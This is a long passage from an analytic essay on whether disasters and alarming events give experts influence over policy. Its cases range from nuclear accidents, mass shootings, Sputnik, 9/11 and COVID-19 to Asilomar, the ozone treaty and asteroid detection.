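Finally, officials avoid experts who share the blame. The people who know most about a failed system are often the ones who designed, ran or inspected it, and an accident damages their credibility when their knowledge is most useful. A specialist who had resisted can gain credibility instead, as Frances Kelsey did after thalidomide. Officials may therefore look for outsiders, who are not to blame but need time to learn the subject.

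### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power is a useful test of these ideas because it had a large, well-organised body of experts long before its first famous accident, and governments responded very differently to its three best-known accidents.

A cooling fault started the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, and other mechanical failures and operators' mistakes made it worse. The partial meltdown released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but officials contradicted one another in public, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

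After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed and inspected the plant. John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president, led the inquiry, and its members included physicists, engineers, a state governor, a sociologist and a woman who lived near the plant. The Kemeny commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five commissioners but removed the chairman from his post. The NRC then introduced stricter requirements on operator training, emergency planning and how people interact with machines. An event can therefore discredit a regulator's leaders and also lead to more rules for the regulator to enforce.

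The companies that ran American reactors also responded. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards, inspects plants and compares their performance. It relies heavily on peer pressure, since the managers of a badly run plant know that other companies will see the results. Birkland found that the accident had few concrete results, but he was studying Congress, and much of the change took place at the regulator and in the industry.

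Among other governments, France and the Netherlands sent observers and several reviewed their own safety rules, but none pressed successfully for a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated body for nuclear cooperation, reassessed its voluntary safety standards. In 1982 it began sending expert teams to review plants when governments invited them.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected high radiation two days later and Swedish officials demanded an explanation. No international law required governments to warn their neighbours of such an accident.

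Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna in July 1986 and drafted two conventions in less than four weeks. One requires states to give early notice of an accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how states ask for and offer help. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The drafters could draw on voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

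The drafts were ready by mid-August, before Soviet scientists gave their detailed account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna on 25 August. The conventions therefore did not draw on what specialists learned there about why the reactor exploded. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety studied the causes and in 1986, relying on Soviet information, put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 it revised its view and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Haas was explicit that his theory concerns the influence of expert advice, not its correctness. In this case, officials and the public had listened to advice that the experts later changed.

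An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 cut off the Fukushima plant's power supply, and three reactors melted down. More than 100,000 people left their homes. Like Chernobyl, the accident was rated level 7, the highest on the international scale. That June the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international experts review one reactor in ten over three years, at plants chosen at random. The action plan that governments approved in September encouraged such reviews but left them voluntary. Switzerland later tried to add stricter design requirements to an existing nuclear safety convention, but in 2015 the convention's members adopted only a non-binding declaration.

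Japan's government changed much more. In 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced a regulator that had belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power. One of its five seats went to the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki, who had led the committee that warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could strike anywhere along that stretch of coast. He served for two years. The chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had made his career in Japan's nuclear research establishment, so the government either could not make a clean break with the old experts or chose not to. No reactor can restart without the authority's approval, and in 2024 it refused an application for the first time.

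| Sign of influence | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Intense in the United States; considerable abroad | Intense across Europe and beyond | Intense worldwide |
| Access | Seats on the Kemeny commission | Drafting meetings at the IAEA | IAEA conferences; seats on Japan's new regulator |
| Adoption | New American safety requirements | Two binding conventions | Voluntary international plan; new Japanese rules |
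| Delegated powers | Stricter rules for the NRC to enforce; inspections by an industry body | Information and coordination duties for the IAEA, but no power to inspect plants | None internationally; power to refuse restarts in Japan |

### Whether harm or the existing institution gave experts authority

Nuclear accidents suggest that visible harm alone doesn't determine whether experts gain authority. Chernobyl did more visible harm than Three Mile Island and led to treaties, but Fukushima, a level 7 accident with mass evacuations, led to no binding international agreement. Three Mile Island did very little physical harm, yet it changed how Americans regulated and ran their reactors. It did frighten people, so it still fits the claim that experts gain influence after an alarming event, even one that does little harm.

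The IAEA very probably sped up the 1986 conventions, but its existence can't explain why governments signed conventions after only one of the three accidents, because it was founded in 1957 and was available after all of them. It had technical specialists and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. The alternatives were poor. The Soviet Union could veto action in the Security Council, the General Assembly had little nuclear expertise, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, made up mostly of Western economies, did not include the Soviet Union. Governments that lack a suitable forum usually take longer to agree on a treaty. Even the treaty banning landmines, which its supporters deliberately rushed, took 14 months to negotiate.

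What governments wanted differed more between the two accidents. Chernobyl's fallout landed on other countries, while most of Fukushima's blew out over the Pacific. In 1986 governments had just discovered a gap in international law, and closing it required little of them, because promising to warn neighbouring countries did not affect how they ran their own reactors. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness also made Soviet cooperation easier. By 2011 the easier measures were already in force. Amano was asking governments to let foreign experts inspect plants that the governments had not selected, and several of them objected.

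This pattern fits Löblová's emphasis on demand better than Haas's on uncertainty, because officials were highly uncertain after all three accidents. On this reading, cross-border harm made governments want an agreement in 1986, and the institution determined who wrote it and how quickly. Three cases can't establish this because the accidents differed in too many other ways.

The IAEA had also been shaped partly by an earlier accident, Three Mile Island. Its review teams and its guidelines on notification and assistance date from the years between that accident and Chernobyl. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded an association that inspects its members' plants, modelled on the body that American companies had set up in 1979.

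## How often events change policy, and in which direction

People who argue that disasters bring reform usually cite a few cases, such as thalidomide and Chernobyl. Those disasters did bring reform, but we can't tell from them how often reform follows a disaster, because people rarely cite the disasters that changed nothing. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, for example, many experts called for better international coordination, but governments signed no new binding agreement.

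### Why famous cases mislead

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose researchers track many dangers in many countries and collect 1,000 records, each covering one danger in one country for one year. A serious event happens in 100 of the records.

| Illustrative case | Major reform | No major reform | Chance of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years with a serious event | 10 | 90 | 10 percent |
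| 900 years without one | 9 | 891 | 1 percent |

To learn whether events matter, researchers have to compare how often reform follows an event with how often it comes in a quiet year. Here, reform is ten times as likely after an event. Looking at only some of the cases can mislead. More than half of the 19 reforms followed an event, yet 90 of the 100 events led to no reform, and a study of only the ten that did would suggest that events always work. If 90 of the quiet years had brought reform instead of 9, the chance would be 10 percent in both rows, and the same ten cases would be no evidence that events matter.

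This selection problem is hard to avoid because failures leave few records, for example when no legislator introduces a bill. The best-known theories of policymaking, including those of Kingdon and Downs, include the idea that crises bring reform, but Boin and 't Hart (2022) point out in *From crisis to reform?* that empirical research does not confirm it. Researchers have found that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, although it can be an important precursor.

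### Natural hazards and disaster policy in 85 countries

One way around the problem is to include every country with usable data, whether or not it reformed. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this for 85 countries between 2007 and 2015 in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. In 2005, governments had adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan for reducing losses from disasters. Many then reported every two years on 22 activities in areas such as early warning and public education, rating their progress on each from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

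Nohrstedt and colleagues took each country's average score for 2011–2015 and subtracted its average for 2007–2011. They compared this change with the natural hazards the country had suffered in the earlier period, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each hazard figure by the country's long-term average, because a flood that is exceptional in one country may be ordinary in another.

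The relationship between unusually bad disaster years and countries' improvement was very weak and slightly negative on all four measures, though it should have been positive if disasters drove reform. The result was much the same after allowing for income and each country's starting score, and with the long-term average calculated over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years. Nohrstedt stresses in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that neither a country's level of development nor the type of disaster made a difference.

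Individual countries varied widely. Japan's economic losses were 3.4 times their long-term average, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, yet it reported no change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times their average, and it reported a gain of 0.85 points, the second largest in the study. Swaziland reported the largest gain, 1.55 points, after a period when hazards affected fewer of its people than usual.

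The study relied on governments' grades of themselves, and the average gain in each policy area was only 0.15 to 0.25 points, so there was little change for disasters to explain. Japan scored zero despite its new nuclear regulator, which suggests that the scores miss some important reforms. The disaster database includes any event that killed ten people or affected a hundred, and many events of that size are too common and unsurprising to count as focusing events in Birkland's sense. The study is therefore good evidence that a run of bad floods and storms doesn't by itself lead governments to prepare better, but weaker evidence about a single shock on the scale of Chernobyl.

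Very severe damage may even hinder reform. In a model by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (*Defocusing disasters?*, 2026), a climate disaster has two opposing effects. It convinces voters that climate change is dangerous, which gives politicians a reason to cut emissions. It also destroys property, and rebuilding takes money the government could have spent on cutting emissions. When the damage is severe enough, the second effect can outweigh the first, even though voters are more worried than before.

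Galanis and colleagues use the example of a series of windstorms that struck western Europe in 1990. The countries with the greatest damage relative to their economies had the largest rise in public concern about global warming and the smallest growth in the number of new climate laws. In Luxembourg, where the damage came to 3 percent of national income, the share of people seriously concerned about global warming rose by 30 percent between 1989 and 1991. It was also the only country in the comparison that did not pass climate laws more often after the storms than before. The researchers call this an illustration of their model rather than a definitive test. Few countries had usable data, and the researchers counted some laws passed as late as 2010, which many other things could have influenced.

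Events appear to play a larger role in local policy. A comparison of 15 American communities after extreme weather found that a high-impact event was necessary but not sufficient for a community to adopt policies for the future. Democratic communities also needed concentrated media attention, and Republican ones needed recent experience of other unusual weather. Even then, according to Galanis and colleagues, the communities rarely proposed to reduce emissions. They mostly tried to manage the risk of another flood or storm, so an expert who wanted them to address the underlying cause would rarely have succeeded.

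### Mass shootings and gun laws in fifty states

Mass shootings give researchers a cleaner comparison, because nobody can predict which state will have the next one. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected all the gun bills they could find in the fifty American states from 1990 to 2014, a total of 20,409, about one in six of which became law. They counted shootings unconnected to gangs, drugs or other crime in which the attacker killed at least four people, at least three of them neither relatives nor romantic partners. For each shooting, they compared the change in gun legislation in the state where it happened with the change in other states over the same years.

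A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15 percent the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 percent, and shootings that received more television coverage were followed by more bills. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of American gun deaths in the period studied, but one death in a mass shooting had roughly the same effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides, though Luca and colleagues warn that this last figure is imprecise.

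The laws passed after a shooting depended on which party controlled the legislature. Republican legislatures enacted 115 percent more laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in the laws enacted by Democratic legislatures. They also found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings that killed ten or more people. Legislatures of both parties tightened the law more often after those shootings, but only 11 cases support that result.

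These results make sense if legislators learn nothing new from a shooting about which gun laws work, and use the attention it draws to pass laws they already favoured. Many Republicans argue that armed citizens can stop an attacker, so they see a shooting as a reason to allow more guns. Organisation also matters. Luca and colleagues cite research showing that groups in favour of gun control had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control groups, which had since become better organised, to be better prepared with specific proposals after later shootings.

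A single event can lead lawmakers to both tighten and loosen gun laws. Within a month of the February 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from people judged dangerous. A year later it allowed classroom teachers to carry guns.

Luca and colleagues paid readers to classify each law as tightening or loosening, but the two readers of a law agreed only about half the time. After setting aside the disputed and neutral laws, the researchers could use just 37 percent of the total to judge direction. Their method also can't detect a shooting's nationwide effect, because it compares states with one another. Even so, the contrast between bills and laws fits the earlier finding that friction grows at later stages of the policy process. A shooting reliably produced proposals, but legislatures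 passed laws mainly where a majority already wanted them.

### Framing contests

In *Crisis exploitation*, the political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell call the struggle over how to interpret an event a framing contest. After a major disruption, officials and their critics offer rival accounts of what caused it, who was responsible and what should follow. Both sides are trying to escape blame, protect their political standing and promote the policies they support.

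Boin and 't Hart describe two typical accounts of an event. Officials who run the existing system tend to blame outside forces, such as the weather, a foreign government or unforeseeable bad luck, which implies that the government should repair the damage and carry on. Critics tend to present the same event as a symptom of a deeper fault, which implies reform. What happens next depends largely on which side's account wins. That is hard to predict, because it depends on the skill of the people involved and the public mood as well as on the facts.

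An expert whose warning has just come true starts with an advantage in the debate over what caused the harm. That advantage doesn't extend to who is to blame or what to do next, which are political questions on which she may have no more standing than anyone else. If the pressure to act is strong enough, a government may adopt a poor policy because doing nothing looks worse.

A government can therefore change policy a great deal without learning anything. By Birkland's definition in *Lessons of Disaster*, a government has learned from an event only if the new policy addresses the causes of the failure that the event revealed. The American drug law of 1962 would only partly meet that standard.

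### Sputnik and the case for going faster

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Specialists learned little from it, since the Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile that August. One American admiral dismissed it as a piece of iron that almost anyone could launch. The public was more alarmed and wondered what would stop the Soviets from putting up a larger satellite armed with nuclear weapons.

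Scientists who wanted more public money for research benefited quickly from Sputnik. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the Second World War, had proposed a national science foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million. Congress eventually created the foundation but gave it $3.5 million for its first full year. By 1959 its annual budget was three times what it had been before Sputnik. President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser within weeks of the launch. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into teaching science, mathematics and languages.

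Sputnik is good evidence that an event can bring experts influence without hurting anyone. But most Americans took it to mean that their country had fallen behind in a race, which helped the experts who wanted to speed up. Politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead in missiles.

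In January 1958, after Sputnik, Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes. A treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit did not follow until 1967. People could use Sputnik to argue for either restraint or competition, but competition had more advocates and an obvious way to spend money.

### The attacks of 11 September and the Iraq war

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to major changes in American policy within months. Experts had already proposed some of these changes. Early in 2001, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had recommended a single agency for homeland security, with little effect. Congress created a Department of Homeland Security in 2002.

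The September 11 attacks also strengthened a group that had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. The Project for the New American Century, a small think tank, had called for this since the late 1990s. George W. Bush had campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy. Among his advisers, Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld favoured using American power against hostile governments, while Secretary of State Colin Powell was more cautious, and neither side dominated before the attacks.

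Iraq had not taken part in the September 11 attacks, but they made the general outlook of Cheney and Rumsfeld seem right, since both had long said that hostile regimes and terrorists were a serious threat to the United States. The attacks made it much easier to argue that the country could not tolerate a government that had once made chemical and biological weapons and might pass them to terrorists. The public had not been asking for a war with Iraq until the administration began to argue for one. Some writers give more weight to American interests in oil, but on that account too, the attacks provided an opening for a policy that its supporters already wanted.

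Specialists who objected to invading Iraq had little effect. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had pressed the new Bush administration to act against al-Qaeda in January 2001. He later recalled that on the day after the September 11 attacks, Bush asked him to look for an Iraqi connection. In September 2002, 33 international relations scholars paid for an advertisement in the *New York Times* arguing that the war was not in the national interest. Hans Blix, who had directed the IAEA when it drafted the Chernobyl conventions, was by then leading the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that his team needed several more months. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and investigators afterwards found no stockpiles of the weapons it was meant to remove.

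Clarke's case is the most awkward for anyone who hopes an event will vindicate the experts. He had warned about the right enemy, and the attacks publicly proved him right. That made him a credible witness but did not give him control over what the administration did next.

The September 11 attacks led officials to think about much larger dangers. Cheney was especially worried about terrorists with biological weapons, and the government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American. This is somewhat encouraging for people who warn of unprecedented risks, because it shows that officials can reason from one kind of attack to a different and far deadlier kind, though the same reasoning also helped make the case for invading Iraq.

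### COVID-19 and the authority of health experts

Health experts had warned of a pandemic for decades before COVID-19, and few warnings have come true on such a scale. In early 2020 governments around the world followed their advice on closing schools and restricting travel. Scientists shared genetic data on the virus almost immediately and developed effective vaccines within a year.

Keeping that authority proved harder. Boin and 't Hart describe arguments that lasted as long as the pandemic, over how dangerous the virus was, whether masks worked and whether schools should close. Every account had to change as new evidence came in, and opponents could present each change as proof that the authorities had been wrong. As the social harm from restrictions grew, these disputes gradually wore down the authority many governments had at the start.

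In the United States, scientists and health officials lost standing after a disaster that experts had predicted. Pew Research Center surveys found that 87 percent of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, compared with 73 percent in the autumn of 2023, with a slight recovery afterwards. Many health officials also lost delegated powers, the fourth sign of influence. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws by September 2021 limiting what public health authorities could order in an emergency.

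The pandemic also led to little spending to prepare for the next one. Congress approved roughly $4.6 trillion for the response and for economic relief. In September 2021 the White House proposed $65 billion more over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never provided most of it. This resembles Healy and Malhotra's finding that, in smaller disasters, voters rewarded spending on relief but not on preparedness. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025.

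International negotiators achieved more, though slowly. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in December 2021 to draft a pandemic treaty and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The Chernobyl conventions, which required much less of governments, took five months. The agreement covers prevention and the sharing of vaccines and other medical supplies, but the WHO has no power to enforce it. Negotiators could not agree on how countries should share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, so they left this to an annex, which governments had to settle before the treaty could open for signature. At least 60 countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

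The United States moved in the opposite direction. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration rejected amendments that had strengthened the WHO's health regulations. The next month the health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. The most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines are based on mRNA technology.

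The length of the pandemic may explain some of the backlash. In a short crisis, opponents have less time to organise against the experts' advice and less evidence of its drawbacks. But a danger that unfolds over months or years, with measures that affect ordinary people's daily lives, could provoke a similar backlash.

### The chance that experts get the change they wanted

Nobody has measured how often an event produces the change that experts on the issue wanted. Nohrstedt and colleagues counted reported progress regardless of who had proposed it, and Luca and colleagues counted laws without checking whether gun violence researchers had recommended them. Sputnik, 11 September and COVID-19 can't be used to estimate a rate either, because they are as famous as thalidomide and have the same selection problem. But they show that after experts' warnings come true, policy can change greatly in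 ways that go against those experts' advice.

After an ordinary serious event, experts should expect to fail more often than not, probably by a wide margin. To succeed, they need the government to make a major change, and the change must be one they wanted. If each had an even chance, experts would succeed one time in four. Even chances seem too high for both, since disasters had no detectable effect on reported progress in 85 countries, and legislatures mostly did not pass stricter gun laws after a mass shooting.

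After a very large shock, some major change becomes almost certain, so the experts' chances depend mainly on whether it goes in their direction. That depends partly on who holds power at the time, which experts can't control. Preparation is easier to influence. In a study of Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York City in 2012, Surminski and her co-authors concluded that whether an event leads to action may depend heavily on earlier planning and on the capacity of the organisations involved. City officials dealing with an emergency have little time to think about long-term policy.

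A low chance of success after an event can still be higher than the chance in a quiet year, so these results don't refute the claim that events improve the odds. But the improvement is smaller than the famous cases suggest, and events can also make the odds worse. Supporters of stricter gun laws in Republican states were often worse off a year after a mass shooting than before it, and so were many American health officials after 2020.

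## When experts gained influence before a disaster

Experts can change policy before a disaster, and they often fail to get the change they want even after one has proved them right. Scientists who warned about gene splicing, the ozone layer and asteroids all changed policy before the danger had caused mass harm, though alarming events may have helped in the last two cases. All three are famous successes, so they show that early influence is possible but not how common it is.

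### Recombinant DNA and the scientists' moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned him to object. SV40 had already caused a scare when researchers found it in polio vaccines given to several million people. Their cancer rates showed no change, but a fuller study was still to come. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

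By 1973 biologists had an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from almost any source would stick together. At a conference that June, participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that scientists universally observed it, although many had protested.

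About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it later issued its rules, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg chose the participants himself and that 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the end. The biologist David Baltimore told the opening session that if the scientists could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold laboratories liable, and one suggested that even the secretary of labor might have authority over the research. These warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

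The next morning they voted to resume work with safeguards based on the estimated risk. These included secure laboratories and "biological containment", the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, among them James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for the moratorium. A new NIH advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976.

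Kefauver's drug bill passed only after years of hearings and a disaster, while the Asilomar statement became federal policy in a day. The Asilomar scientists didn't need a disaster, mainly because they controlled the dangerous activity. They could stop their own experiments without a law, and most of the people whose work would be restricted were at the meeting. The NIH also paid for much of the research, so it could enforce rules by making them a condition of its grants.

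That control had limits. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The conference left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. It also did not formally discuss an open letter from the group Science for the People, which argued that biologists should not regulate the field alone. Over the next few years, towns and states debated their own restrictions, opponents went to court, and members of Congress drafted bills, none of which became law.

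Berg later credited the scientists' success to having warned of the risk themselves, even though doing so somewhat hindered their own work. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he doubted that the method would work for later disputes such as embryonic stem cell research, where commercial interests and religious convictions were already established. At Asilomar, the scientists had agreed on a plan before a lasting opposition could form.

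No disaster confirmed the Asilomar scientists' fears. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and Berg reported that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Asilomar is therefore clear evidence against the claim that experts gain influence only after visible harm. But it doesn't show whether officials can recognise the right experts in advance, because the danger that gained these experts their influence turned out to be much smaller than they had feared.

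### The ozone layer before the hole

Scientists who worried about the ozone layer did not control the chemicals that threatened it, because companies made them and millions of people used them. These chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), are stable and non-toxic, and manufacturers put them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs would drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where radiation would break them up and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Losing ozone would let through more of the ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer, but nobody had yet measured any loss.

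Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act on the risk without waiting for proof. By 1978 the agency had banned CFCs from nonessential aerosols, affecting products worth about $3 billion. Militello (2019) observes in *The Battle of Montreal* that American chemical companies found replacements quickly. The ban levelled off world CFC emissions for a few years, until other uses grew enough to outweigh the cut.

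Chemists had therefore won a binding national rule based on a hypothesis. The low cost of the remedy did much to make up for the lack of visible harm, since consumers lost almost nothing when deodorant came in a different can. The law's low standard of proof also helped. European law, according to Militello, allowed a ban only when the science was certain, and the European Community resisted controls for another decade.

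In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but did not limit CFCs. They also agreed to work towards a protocol that might limit them. Two months later British scientists published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing that ozone there in the early spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. The scientists had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

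Negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began in late 1986, and governments signed it on 16 September 1987. It required countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it in stages.

### The dispute over the Antarctic hole

In the popular account, the discovery of the ozone hole led to the Montreal Protocol. Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* notes that the protocol followed the discovery by "only two years". If this account is right, the ozone case supports the claim that experts gain influence only after a visible event.

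Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the Senate that the treaty was preventive and rested on unproven theory. He recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists had considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. Proof that CFCs were responsible came only after the signing. Preliminary results from an Antarctic expedition arrived about two weeks later, and an international panel confirmed the damage in March 1988.

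Militello agrees that the ozone hole had a negligible effect on the talks. He gives more weight to American scientists and agencies, to the United Nations Environment Programme, which had promoted an agreement since 1977, and to the commercial interests of American firms.

The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that evidence alone did not move the negotiators. She emphasises the role of "knowledge brokers", people who interpret scientific findings for policymakers. She also argues that the ozone hole created a sense of crisis that made precaution seem reasonable, even though the negotiators had formally set the hole aside because nobody could explain it. On her account, an event can change which arguments officials find persuasive without adding to the evidence they officially consider.

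Benedick knows what negotiators said to one another, but he also had a reason to present the treaty as an act of foresight. He described the hole as alarming, which is consistent with Litfin's interpretation. The timing is also inconclusive, because governments had agreed to pursue a protocol before the hole was discovered, but industry and several governments softened their opposition only afterward.

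The chemical companies' position may have mattered more than the ozone hole. An alliance of about 500 American firms that made or used CFCs had formed in 1980 to fight regulation, but in 1986 it supported an international agreement. Militello attributes the change partly to bad publicity and partly to the prospect of a treaty milder than existing American law. A treaty would also bind the American firms' European competitors. European producers opposed an agreement for longer. During the talks, the Americans found an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company.

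Substitutes are part of the explanation, but they were not readily available. Opponents of controls argued that for most uses, substitutes did not exist or cost too much. American officials argued that manufacturers would not resume serious research on substitutes until they expected large cuts. If the officials were right, the prospect of regulation helped produce the substitutes that made regulation affordable. Experts can sometimes start this process with a credible threat of rules, if the industry believes it can profit from the substitutes.

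Whichever account of the ozone hole is right, the claim that experts gain influence only after visible harm fails, because nobody had identified anyone injured by ozone loss. The claim that they gain influence only after some event is harder to judge. The hole came too late to explain the American aerosol ban, which followed a scientific paper. A defender could call the paper an event, but then almost any new finding would count, and the claim would mean only that experts gain influence after they have something to report.

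The later proof still led governments to expand the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90 and bring forward the dates for ending their use. It also showed how risky waiting would have been. The concentration of chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from 0.6 to over 2 parts per billion, before it visibly affected ozone, and then the seasonal collapse began. Because CFCs last for decades, even an immediate halt could not have reversed the damage quickly.

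### Asteroids and a collision on Jupiter

Astronomers faced less opposition than the ozone scientists, but the danger they described seemed remote. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid or comet had wiped out the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on impacts the next year, but little followed. In 1989 an asteroid passed close to Earth, and an association of aerospace engineers raised the danger with the House of Representatives' science committee. In 1990 the committee directed NASA to study how to find such objects, reasoning that a collision was extremely unlikely but would be so destructive that it was prudent to prepare.

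NASA published the result, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. Twenty-four specialists from four continents concentrated on objects more than a kilometre across, which strike Earth between one and several times in a million years and could affect the whole planet. They proposed a network of six new telescopes, which was never built. It would have cost about $50 million, plus $10 to $15 million a year to run, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* by Landis, Johnson and Fast.

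In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter while astronomers watched. That same week, the House committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large objects near Earth within ten years. The collision harmed nobody and did not change the odds of an impact on Earth, but it showed that such collisions still happen.

Even so, the collision didn't secure the survey. Morrison (2000), in *Spaceguard Survey of Near Earth Asteroids*, recalls that NASA appointed a committee to work out how to meet the request, then effectively rejected the committee's recommendations in 1995. The agency changed course only in 1998. That March, astronomers announced that an asteroid might strike Earth in 2028, then ruled out an impact the next day after checking older photographs. Television documentaries were also publicising the hazard. In May, NASA committed itself to finding 90 percent of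 the kilometre-sized objects within ten years and raised the search budget to about $3.5 million a year.

The researchers adapted old, little-used telescopes instead of building new ones. In 2000 one astronomer calculated that at their current rate they would not reach the goal until 2015. They reached it at the end of 2010, about two years late.

In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. According to *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, a report by the agency's inspector general, NASA had found only about 10 percent of them by 2014 and expected to miss the deadline. It did miss the deadline, as paying for the telescopes had been much harder than setting the target.

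Then, in February 2013, a meteor about 18 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia. The blast injured more than 1,600 people, mostly with broken glass, and killed nobody. Lindley Johnson, who ran the search programme, called it "a cosmic wake-up call". NASA notes that a United Nations working group was meeting in Vienna that same day to finish its recommendations on defending Earth from asteroids. Later that year the General Assembly endorsed an international warning network and a group to plan missions. The meteor deserves only part of the credit, because specialists had drafted the proposals before it exploded, just as the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions had written their guidelines before that accident.

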